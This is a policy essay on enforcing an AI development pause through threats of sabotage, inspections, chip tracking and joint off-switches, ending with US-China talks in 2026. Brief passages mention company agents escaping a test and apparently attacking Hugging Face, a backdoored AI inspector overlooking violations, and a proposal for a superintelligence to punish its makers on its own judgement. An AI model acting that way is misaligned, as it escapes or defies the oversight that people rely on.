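A state that expects to lose its chance to attack may act before it has good evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody could launch a preemptive strike against it. Hardened datacenters would be less tempting targets once they were finished, but building them takes months or years, during which a rival can see that its attack will soon stop working.

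Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that the rival will cross the red line, and believes that a crossing would end in disaster unless an attack stopped it. An attack has an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting a ruinous war. If the leader attacks at once, the total risk of disaster is about 15%, as in the earlier example with the same figures. If it waits, and attacks only if the rival crosses, the risk is

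0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.084, or about 8%.

Waiting is clearly better. Now suppose satellite photographs show the rival preparing to move its project into a mountain, where an attack would have only a 20% chance of success. The risk of waiting becomes

0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.246, or about 25%.

The leader is now safer attacking at once, even though it has learned nothing new about whether the rival will cross the line. The figures are invented, but the reversal does not depend on the exact numbers. Under these assumptions, attacking at once is safer whenever hardening would cut an attack's chance of success below about 54%.

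The leader might threaten to sabotage any recursion, and the rival might start digging to protect its datacenters. The leader's generals then tell their president that they can destroy the project now but not in six months. The president demands that the digging stop. The rival refuses, because stopping would leave the datacenters exposed to the country that has just threatened them, and the president orders the strike. The threat would then have caused both the digging and the attack. A covert attacker can face a similar deadline if the rival is about to replace the software the attacker has broken into.

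Public discussion of strikes could start this sequence even without an official threat. The American think tank CNAS published a report that raised military strikes on Chinese datacenters as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) says that critics widely called the idea reckless. CNAS doesn't make American policy, but a Chinese official who read the report would have another reason to start building underground.

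### Retaliation against something other than AI

A state that suffers a maiming attack may be unwilling or unable to retaliate against the attacker's AI projects. Suppose the United States has paused frontier AI training and cuts the power to a Chinese AI laboratory. China has no American frontier training run to sabotage in return, so it attacks the software that runs American ports. The United States, unsure whether this is retaliation or the start of a war over Taiwan, sends its fleet to sea. China interprets this as the start of a blockade.

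*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which an AI agent plays China and attacks American ports and logistics. American leaders have little time to decide whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. The Chinese side gains mainly from this delay and confusion, so it does not need to do permanent damage. When the American team protects its main transport hubs but leaves commercial services exposed, the agent attacks the ports again and opens new campaigns against logistics software. The exercise was not about maiming attacks, but if a port attack is useful in war because its meaning is hard to interpret, it is a poor way to send a limited message in peacetime.

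A conflict that did not begin over AI can also lead to retaliation against AI infrastructure. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters as retaliation for the American and Israeli military campaign. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then issued a list of targets that named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Iran chose targets that it could reach and that its enemies valued, and a state whose AI project had just failed might do the same.

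Delaney gives another reason to doubt that states could confine a conflict to AI. Countries build AI infrastructure into their economies and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended. A datacenter that trains models could also be running a navy's supply system. The more extreme of the possible maiming attacks Delaney lists would affect far more than AI projects. They include frequent assassinations of leading researchers, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics throughout the continental United States.

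### If only missiles are left

Escalation can be controlled only if a state has mild options to start with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could remove those options and leave the state able to threaten only missile strikes.

That would change the leader's decision a great deal. In the previous section's example, a leader who saw a 30% chance of disaster and had an attack with an 80% chance of success could accept up to about a 26% risk of war. If hacking a laboratory carried a 2% risk of war, it would be well within that limit. If a missile strike carried a 30% risk, it would exceed the limit, and the leader would have to either bluff or accept a risk that was too high by their own estimates.

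A missile does serious damage without first warning the target to stop, as a cyberattack can. Long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and a government that sees several approaching may have only minutes to guess whether these do. Shorter-range or slower weapons would reduce the danger of a wrong guess, but it would be harder to reach deep into China or the United States with them.

Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. He reasons that maiming attacks are less likely to escalate to physical strikes if rivals can still see into each other's projects and disrupt them by hacking. That makes sense as a way to avoid war, despite the risk of theft.

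A long pause could push the leading state from hacking towards missiles, because any advantage it had in hacking would shrink as the rival's AI caught up. Its threat to corrupt a training run could therefore become a threat to bomb the data centre, even if nobody had chosen to escalate.

### States outside the pause

MAIM lets any state act if it feels threatened, and states other than the United States and China might do so. Two states form two possible pairings of attacker and target, since either could attack the other. Five states form 20, and a pause agreed by two of them covers only two of those pairings.

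Russia is the outsider most likely to cause trouble. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that deterrence could become unstable even if good security stopped only some states' hackers, because those states might see few other ways to survive.

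An agreement between the United States and China could reassure Russia, since neither would be about to dominate it. But it could also alarm Russia, depending on the terms. If both countries improved their security to keep their paused models away from terrorists, they would also keep out Russian spies. Russia would then face two countries that were months from a recursion and might resume together, and it could no longer see or steal their work.

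Suppose Russia reacts by covertly damaging an American datacenter. The United States has spent a year watching China for signs of cheating, so it suspects China and ends the pause, even though both countries had complied. China then has to decide whether to restart its own project or attack the American one. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could help third parties deceive rival powers and spread propaganda on a large scale, so an outsider could also provoke such a quarrel on purpose.

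A state outside the agreement could also race toward the red line while the United States and China waited, and one of them would then have to stop it. If one attacked a country friendly to the other, that could set the two powers against each other. A joint warning would be much less likely to do so.

### Does the race create these dangers anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers, like poor visibility, come from the race and not from MAIM. If a rival is close to superintelligence, they say, states will want to stop it whether or not anyone has announced a deterrence regime, and without cooperation "escalation is unavoidable". MAIM would add an escalation ladder, talks about where the red lines are, and ways to verify what each side is doing. States would still have the same reasons to attack, but they would have alternatives to attacking blindly that they had already practised.

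The first half of this reply is persuasive. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if China expected the United States to build superintelligence, it would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, such as limited strikes or cyberattacks on American datacenters. China would face that choice even if no state had announced an escalation ladder.

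Rendall and colleagues describe several other ways a race could lead to war without a sabotage threat. AI is much harder to count than aircraft, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger and each expect to win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The race could also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. Even a groundless fear that AI had made a disarming first strike possible could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

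The second half depends on whether the escalation ladder works. It should help most with false alarms, since a small first step leaves time to discover the mistake. Regular talks could also keep an accident from looking like sabotage, if the two sides believed each other. The ladder would help less with retaliation outside AI, unless both sides agreed beforehand which responses counted as limited. It would help least when a target is about to be moved inside a mountain, because a leader with six months left to strike can't spend four of them on smaller steps.

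A ladder also works only if both sides know about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the important decision-makers must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and they recall a lesson from nuclear crises that there is always someone who hasn't been told. A Chinese general who had never heard of the ladder would see a cyberattack on a datacenter as an ordinary attack rather than a step on the ladder.

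This comparison of a race and a pause uses invented figures. Suppose that two active frontier projects produce four serious alarms a year, and that stopping one project reduces this to two. Explicit threats might double the chance that an alarm leads to an attack, from 5% to 10%, because the plans are ready and a government that has issued a warning doesn't want to look weak. A working escalation ladder might halve the chance that an attack leads to war, from 20% to 10%.

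| Situation | Alarms in a year | Chance an alarm leads to an attack | Chance an attack leads to war | Risk of war in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without explicit threats | 4 | 5% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Race with threats and a working ladder | 4 | 10% | 10% | 3.9% |
| Race with threats, ladder fails | 4 | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |
| Pause with threats and a working ladder | 2 | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Pause with threats, ladder fails | 2 | 10% | 20% | 4.0% |

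In a race, threats make accidental war less likely only if the ladder reduces the danger of each attack by more than the threats increase the number of attacks. Here the two effects cancel out. Hendrycks and Khoja would add that the table leaves out deliberate attacks, which become more tempting as a racing state gets close to superintelligence. Threats could make a race safer overall, even with a poor ladder, if they persuaded states not to get that close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider escalation a serious drawback of MAIM, say they can't determine whether MAIM or an AGI race carries the higher risk of nuclear war.

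A pause with threats looks better than a race with threats, since one of the two projects has stopped. But if the ladder fails, a year of pausing is about as dangerous as a year of racing without explicit threats. Risk also builds up over time, so a two-year pause with a working ladder would have four alarms and a 3.9% risk, the same as one year of racing.

The assumption that pausing halves the alarms could also be too optimistic. If the rival thought the leader was secretly still working, it might mistake every test of an existing model for a restart. But *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a credible American commitment to a moratorium would remove the threat of preventive strikes on the United States by proving that it was not developing superintelligence. If outsiders could confirm this, the alarms might fall by much more than half, though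 the remaining ones would mostly concern the rival's project, which the leader has threatened to attack.

The leader could also pause without threatening anyone. On the table's figures, that would carry a 2.0% risk of war in a year, the same as a pause with a working ladder and half the risk of a pause with a failed ladder. But it would leave the rival free to cross the line, so the leader has to weigh the loss of protection against the added risk of war if a ladder fails.

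The length of the pause affects that choice. A leader that pauses for less time than its lead has nothing to enforce, and threatening sabotage anyway would only give the rival a reason to start digging and to treat its next cooling failure as an attack. A leader that is six months ahead and plans to pause for a year does need to hold the rival back, and has to make its threat early enough for the rival to change its plans. It would then rely on the ladder in the second half of the year, when the rival was at the line and both sides had the least time to correct a mistake.

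## Would the threat work better as the enforcement of an agreed pause?

In a unilateral pause, the leader stops alone and, once its rival reaches the red line, has to hold it back with the threat of sabotage, even though the rival never accepted that line. The leader could instead ask for a reciprocal pause, in which both states agree to stop and each may sabotage the other's project if it restarts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat agreements mainly as a way to make MAIM more stable, so using them to protect a safety pause is an extrapolation.

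### What an agreement would add

Two governments that negotiated a red line would both know where it was. They could let inspectors into each other's datacenters and agree beforehand how each would respond to a violation, so that a limited cyberattack would be less likely to look like the start of a war. Each would also have the other's promise not to attack a project that stayed within the limits, without which a state gains little by stopping.

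To compare these additions, suppose that an agreement makes restraint worth 2 to the earlier rival, which would gain 10 by crossing the line and lose 3 if the leader's sabotage succeeded. Restraint has this value because the leader has stopped too and offers something in return, such as access to chips. (MIRI recommends research on combining threats with inducements and a share of the benefits.) Let p be the chance that the leader successfully punishes a violation, and q the chance that it sabotages the rival even though the rival complied. The rival then does better to comply when p exceeds (8 + 5q) / 13.

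Inspections might raise the leader's chance of noticing a violation to 95%, and an agreed response might raise its willingness to act to 90%. If the attack still has an 80% chance of success, p is 0.68. With q at 2%, the threshold is 0.62 and the rival complies. With q at 20%, the threshold is 0.69 and the rival does slightly better by cheating. If restraint were worth nothing to the rival, the threshold would be at least 0.77, so even good inspections would not be enough. On these invented figures, the agreement needs the inspections, the inducement and the promise.

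An agreement wouldn't necessarily preserve the leader's lead. If both sides stopped where they stood, a leader six months ahead would still be six months ahead a year later, but its rival would have little reason to sign. A common ceiling would be easier to negotiate. The rival could catch up to the ceiling, and the two would be level at the end of the year, as they would after a unilateral pause with perfect deterrence. The leader would give up the same lead but face a smaller risk of war and of being overtaken. It could also negotiate the tests that would allow both sides to resume, so that it wouldn't need its rival's goodwill to resume once it had solved its safety problem.

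However, a state can sign an agreement and still cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's true size largely from defectors.

### Do threats lead to agreements?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They expect that states would rather be able to see and disrupt each other's projects than enter an all-out race that both sides treat as a national emergency. Governments won't hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage gives them one, because a state that can show its datacenters are harmless is less likely to lose them. Deterrence can therefore start with each country's own spies and hackers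 and develop into international verification. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats could push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone.

The nuclear history recounted in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives this some support. The superpowers spent years seeking an advantage through bigger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. The resulting instability led them to negotiate limits on what caused it. But they didn't sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty until 1972, 23 years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. A leader hoping to turn threats into an agreement during a twelve-month pause would have to move much faster. The paper also points out that AI may change considerably while diplomats are still negotiating.

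The obstacle is MIRI's objection that a threat meant to win inspections isn't believable until the inspections are in place. If Beijing knows that Washington can't recognise a recursion from outside, it can turn the inspectors away and expect no sabotage.

This is a serious objection if Washington can see nothing. But a state gives up less by admitting inspectors than by halting its project, so a weaker threat may be enough to get them in. Suppose that refusing inspections raises the chance of a damaging attack by 20 percentage points, because officials assume the worst. If the rival's loss from an attack would be 3, refusing adds 0.6 to its expected loss. A rival with nothing to hide might value its secrecy at less than that and let the inspectors in. One that planned a recursion would value its secrecy more and refuse, so a refusal would give Washington evidence of such a plan.

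Washington could also make refusing inspectors the red line, since a refusal is easy to see. MIRI considers a similar option, in which states threaten assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI. It compares this to blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and warns that any transparency gained by coercion would need very careful checking.

Punishing a state for refusing inspections has a discouraging precedent. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had stopped cooperating with United Nations weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not readmit them for almost four years. China has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not, so it would be more dangerous to bomb and harder to coerce.

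### What satellites and chip counts can settle

A limit on hardware would avoid this circularity better, because outsiders can see much of the hardware without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacenters, which would become targets for inspection. They also propose licences that record where every advanced chip goes, and tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. They designed these measures to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, but states could use the same records to check a pause.

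Counting chips is harder than finding buildings. Suppose the United States estimates that China has about a million advanced chips, but the estimate could be wrong by 10% in either direction. If inspectors find 950,000 at declared sites, the missing 50,000 might be in a secret cluster or might not exist. To be sure of noticing a hidden cluster of 30,000 chips, the United States would need an estimate accurate to about 3%.

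The chips themselves could help. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest firmware that works out a chip's location from the time signals take to reach it from several landmarks. The result is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show that a chip is in China but not which building it is in. Firmware could also stop a chip from connecting to chips outside an approved list, which would make a secret cluster harder to assemble. But China makes some of its own chips, and it would have to install these features on those itself and let American experts check them.

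Satellites and chip counts therefore let a leader detect violations of an agreement about hardware without having inspectors in the country. The leader could see a large unapproved datacenter being built and threaten it. Satellites and chip counts aren't enough to enforce a ban on recursion, because they don't show what the chips in an approved datacenter are doing.

### Inspecting a project without copying it

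A government might refuse inspections for fear that inspectors would steal its research. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI could examine code and commands on site, and both governments could restrict its report to whether the facility was building a forbidden model. A human inspector might remember or leak what else they had seen.

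Both countries would need to check the AI inspector before trusting it. China would worry that an American system was secretly collecting its research, and the United States would worry that a Chinese one had a backdoor that made it overlook violations. They could build one together and test it at length, but their tests might not be good enough, since developing better tests of AI systems is part of the purpose of a safety pause.

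Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty distinguished between two missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned, by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Experts on both sides could check this measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable yet exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

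Inspectors of a pause would only have to show that nobody was training a more capable model, not that a model was safe. Records of which programs ran on which chips, checked against power use and the traffic between chips, might show this reasonably well. A recursion would still be hard to tell from ordinary service to customers, so inspectors would have something clearer to look for if the agreement also banned large training runs.

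### A switch that both sides hold

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable a dangerous project together. They don't explain how one would work, but one could be based on their proposals for chip security. A chip could require a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals and stop working without it. Under a reciprocal pause, every large datacenter might need a weekly signature from both governments.

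Turning off a datacenter this way would kill nobody, and either side could reverse it within minutes if the alarm proved false. It would be clear who had done it and why. A leader who would hesitate to fire a missile might be willing to withhold a signature, so the threat would be easier to believe.

Deciding who may use the switch is difficult. If both governments have to agree, a violator can veto its own punishment. If either can act alone, Washington could switch off Chinese companies' chips during a trade dispute. They might compromise by letting either side stop a datacenter for one week, after which it would restart unless inspectors had found a violation. A third state that hacked the system could still stop both countries' AI at once. A government planning to cheat would use chips that had no switch, so the signatures would work only alongside an accurate count of each country's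 chips.

### Leaving datacenters exposed

An agreement backed by sabotage fails if one side makes its datacenters too hard to sabotage, so Hendrycks and colleagues want a promise, modelled on the ABM Treaty, not to harden them. They argue that rumours of fortification could create dangerous fears even if the fortification were impractical.

The treaty still allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. That is a precedent for the narrower datacenter agreement that would allow defences against drones. The superpowers also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide forbidden work from them. The same promise would be useful between two states in a pause.

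But seeing a building did not always reveal its purpose. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. Governments in a dispute over a datacenter would need an answer much sooner than that.

Promising not to harden datacenters would also require a paused leader to give up more than the superpowers did under the ABM Treaty. The treaty left their cities exposed, but submarines and silos still protected the missiles they would use to retaliate. The promise would expose the leader's AI project, and restarting that project is the leader's least violent response to cheating. A rival could remove this option by disabling the leader's datacenters on the same day it broke the pause.

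Suppose the leader and its rival have equally capable AI at the limit set by the pause, with six months of the pause left. If the rival cheats and the leader notices and restarts at once, they stay roughly level, but both now face the risk the pause was meant to avoid. If the rival first disables the leader's datacenters for six months, it finishes six months ahead, or about five years ahead at the present pace of progress if its AI is improving itself at ten times that pace. The leader would still have its missiles and some of its hackers, but using them could start a war.

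An agreement could let each side keep a small, protected reserve of computing power, under inspection, so that neither could prevent the other from restarting. But if the reserve were large enough to respond to a recursion by the other side, it could probably also run one.

Another drawback is that the agreement would leave its members exposed to states outside it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against missiles from hostile states outside the treaty. Remote sites would spare civilians, and they could also help inspectors if each government kept its frontier project at a few of them and left its urban datacenters to serve customers, but they would not make the frontier project itself any safer.

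### Other ways to enforce a pause

MIRI's proposed limits on chip fabrication and on concentrations of computing power would suit a long pause better than a short one. A ban on new chip factories would not affect the chips a rival already has, so it would hardly slow a project that could reach the prohibited threshold in six months. A limit on existing clusters would work sooner if states agreed on how to reduce them.

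A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would go further and place most frontier computing power in a few sites run by an international organisation. The organisation could cut off members that broke the rules. The members would also control off-switches that the organisation could not override, and a minority vote would be enough to shut a project down.

The size of that minority matters. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 60% chance of voting to stop a real violation and a 5% chance of voting to stop a harmless project. If any single member can use the switch, the group has a 40% chance of stopping a harmless project. If three votes are needed, that chance falls to about 1%, and the chance of stopping a real violation is still about 99%. If all ten have to agree, they almost never stop anything.

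This calculation assumes that members vote independently, but allies often wouldn't. It is also of little use for a pause between only two states, where one vote is half the total. The main obstacle is that the United States and China would have to hand over control of the chips they regard as the basis of their power, which a leader could not arrange during a one-year pause.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, expects a different enforcer, a future superintelligence, to penalize cheating on an AI treaty. He proposes a public agreement that anyone who cheats should lose more than they gain by it. If people endorsed this agreement widely enough, it would appear in AI training data. A superintelligence that shared human ideas of fairness would then know that its makers had cheated, and could refuse to reward them or could punish them.

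The proposal doesn't require anyone to attack a datacenter, and it avoids the circularity objection because no state has to detect the cheating beforehand. It could also add to the threat of sabotage. In the original example, a rival facing a p of 0.51 would still gain 3.3 on average by crossing the line. But it would hold back once it thought there was about a 34% chance that a superintelligence would turn the rival's gain of 10 into a loss of 10.

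A government seems to have little reason to put the chance that high. A state that cheated to dominate its rivals would try to build a superintelligence that obeyed it and ignored other people's treaties. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers. He may be right, but a government that believed him would already have a reason to stop. Teaching AI systems to punish governments on their own judgement could also make the systems harder to control. Manheim presents the agreement as a marginal addition to other measures, which seems fair.

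| Design | What triggers a response | Who responds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause with threats | The rival crosses the leader's line | The leader | The rival never accepted the line |
| Reciprocal pause with inspections | Either side restarts | The other side | Cheating at undeclared sites |
| Limits on chips and clusters | A state builds or keeps too much hardware | Rival states | Delays harmless uses of AI |
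| Multi-sovereign control | Forbidden work at shared sites or outside them | The organisation or a minority of members | Great powers must give up control of their chips |
| Agreed punishment for cheating | A cheat builds a superintelligence | The superintelligence | It may simply obey its makers |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced a pause or any means of enforcing one. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington days later. According to both governments' statements after the visit, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits,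 planned another exchange for November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

An incident channel could help prevent accidents from being mistaken for sabotage. Washington could tell Beijing that a company's agents had escaped from a test and that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

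Lee and Hedlin make this their main concern in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

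By November the United States and China were still setting up the channel, according to a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could be more useful to a pause than anything else announced so far, because two governments that tested models in the same way could more easily agree on when it was safe to resume.

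Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement. Trump, who had opposed regulation, also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

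The two militaries have also expanded their talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two sides were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though progress had been slow. The talks were not about AI, but officers who already know whom to call would help after a maiming attack or a false alarm.

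On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition. Such restrictions slow China's progress, which helps a leading state that pauses alone. If Washington were willing, it could also relax them in return for China stopping at the line and letting inspectors confirm it.
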